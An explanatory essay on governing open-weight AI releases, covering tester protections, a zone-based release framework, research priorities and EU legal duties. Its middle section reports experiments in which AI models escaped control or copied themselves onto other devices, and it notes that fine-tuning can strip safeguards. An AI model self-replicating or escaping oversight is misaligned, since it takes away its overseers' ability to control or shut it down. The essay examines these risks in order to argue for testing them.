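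Bug bounties tell people what they may attack and where to send the results. Testers of hosted AI models have less protection, because a provider may mistake their work for misuse, as happened to Hugging Face, and could close their accounts. A promise not to punish honest testers would help them most. People who test open-weight models need less protection from the developer. For example, GLM-5.3's licence lets almost anyone fine-tune the model and share the result. These testers mainly lack someone competent to report to. The evidence for reporting channels comes from software, where people have used them to report thousands of confirmed flaws. Curl's experience shows that these channels fail without enough people to check the reports.

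Before deciding whether to release a model's weights, a developer could sensibly hold an open contest and then let the people who do best fine-tune the model for a few weeks. The contest would identify some of the few people who tend to make most of the discoveries. This approach would miss contributions from people who succeed only once and from those who join months later with a new idea.

### What the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework asks for

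In a voluntary framework published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test the most dangerous version of a model that others could make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and compare it with models already available. Developers should repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, later training, tools or form of release.

The results put a model in one of three zones. The developer can openly release the weights of a green model. A yellow model needs a staged or restricted release, and a red model stays unpublished until the developer has evaluated it again. If a model turns out to be red after publication, only parties other than the developer can respond, such as the sites that host it and the organisations it threatens.

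Four considerations determine the zone: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what its worst version can do, and how much harm society can absorb. Society can absorb more when its defences improve, so an unchanged model can become safe enough to publish. The framework gives no formula for combining the four and relies on "holistic judgment" instead, so outsiders would find it hard to show that a developer had chosen the wrong zone. METR criticised OpenAI for similar vagueness about its thresholds.

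The framework's list of risks that open weights make worse also omits loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control. Tse and colleagues see "no substantial evidence that open-weight release exacerbates these" risks, and say they will add them if that changes. A model that crosses a red line for loss of control would still be in the red zone, because Tse and colleagues adopt those red lines from an earlier framework for all advanced models.

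This position has some merit. The most striking escape of 2026 involved closed models in OpenAI's own tests, and nobody has documented an open-weight model spreading out of control outside an experiment. But the replication tests suggest at least two ways open weights make the problem worse. First, the closed models in Palisade's tests had no access to their own weights and had to install an open-weight model instead. Second, once a copy runs on somebody else's hardware, no provider can switch it off. In October, a month before the framework came out, Anthropic reported that Z.ai's own GLM-5.2 could spread a smaller model across eight devices. The targets in these experiments were easy, so the evidence of danger is limited, but it is enough to justify including the risk and testing for it before release.

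### Research priorities and legal duties

Casper and colleagues offer a research agenda of 16 unsolved technical problems instead of release rules. The problems concern training data, resistance to tampering, tests of tampered models, staged release and ways to trace models after release. They accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards take substantial resources. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks promising for whole fields of science. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. It is less clear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

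They also want developers to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights. This would help amateurs a great deal, because someone who gets a surprising result from a model can't tell whether it is new unless the developer has published its own findings.

*BioTIER* (2026), a paper on biological risk, notes that the EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have been in force since August 2025. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt the most capable models. Tse and colleagues summarise the Act's code of practice, which expects developers whose open models pose "systemic risk" (the Act's term for large-scale dangers) to evaluate their models, test them against attacks, protect them from theft and intrusion, and track and report serious incidents.

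An open-weight developer will find the last of these duties hard to fulfil, because it can't see how people use its model. It depends on outsiders to tell it what has gone wrong, which is another reason to set up a reporting channel before release.

Someone who modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties if the changes significantly affect the model's abilities or systemic risk. In principle, this could apply to a small group that published a much more dangerous version of an open-weight model. Most hobbyists' changes are probably too minor to count. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

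The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in the same article, thinks Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. The developer of a model like GLM-5.2, which is Chinese and downloaded worldwide, therefore still largely decides whether to release it.
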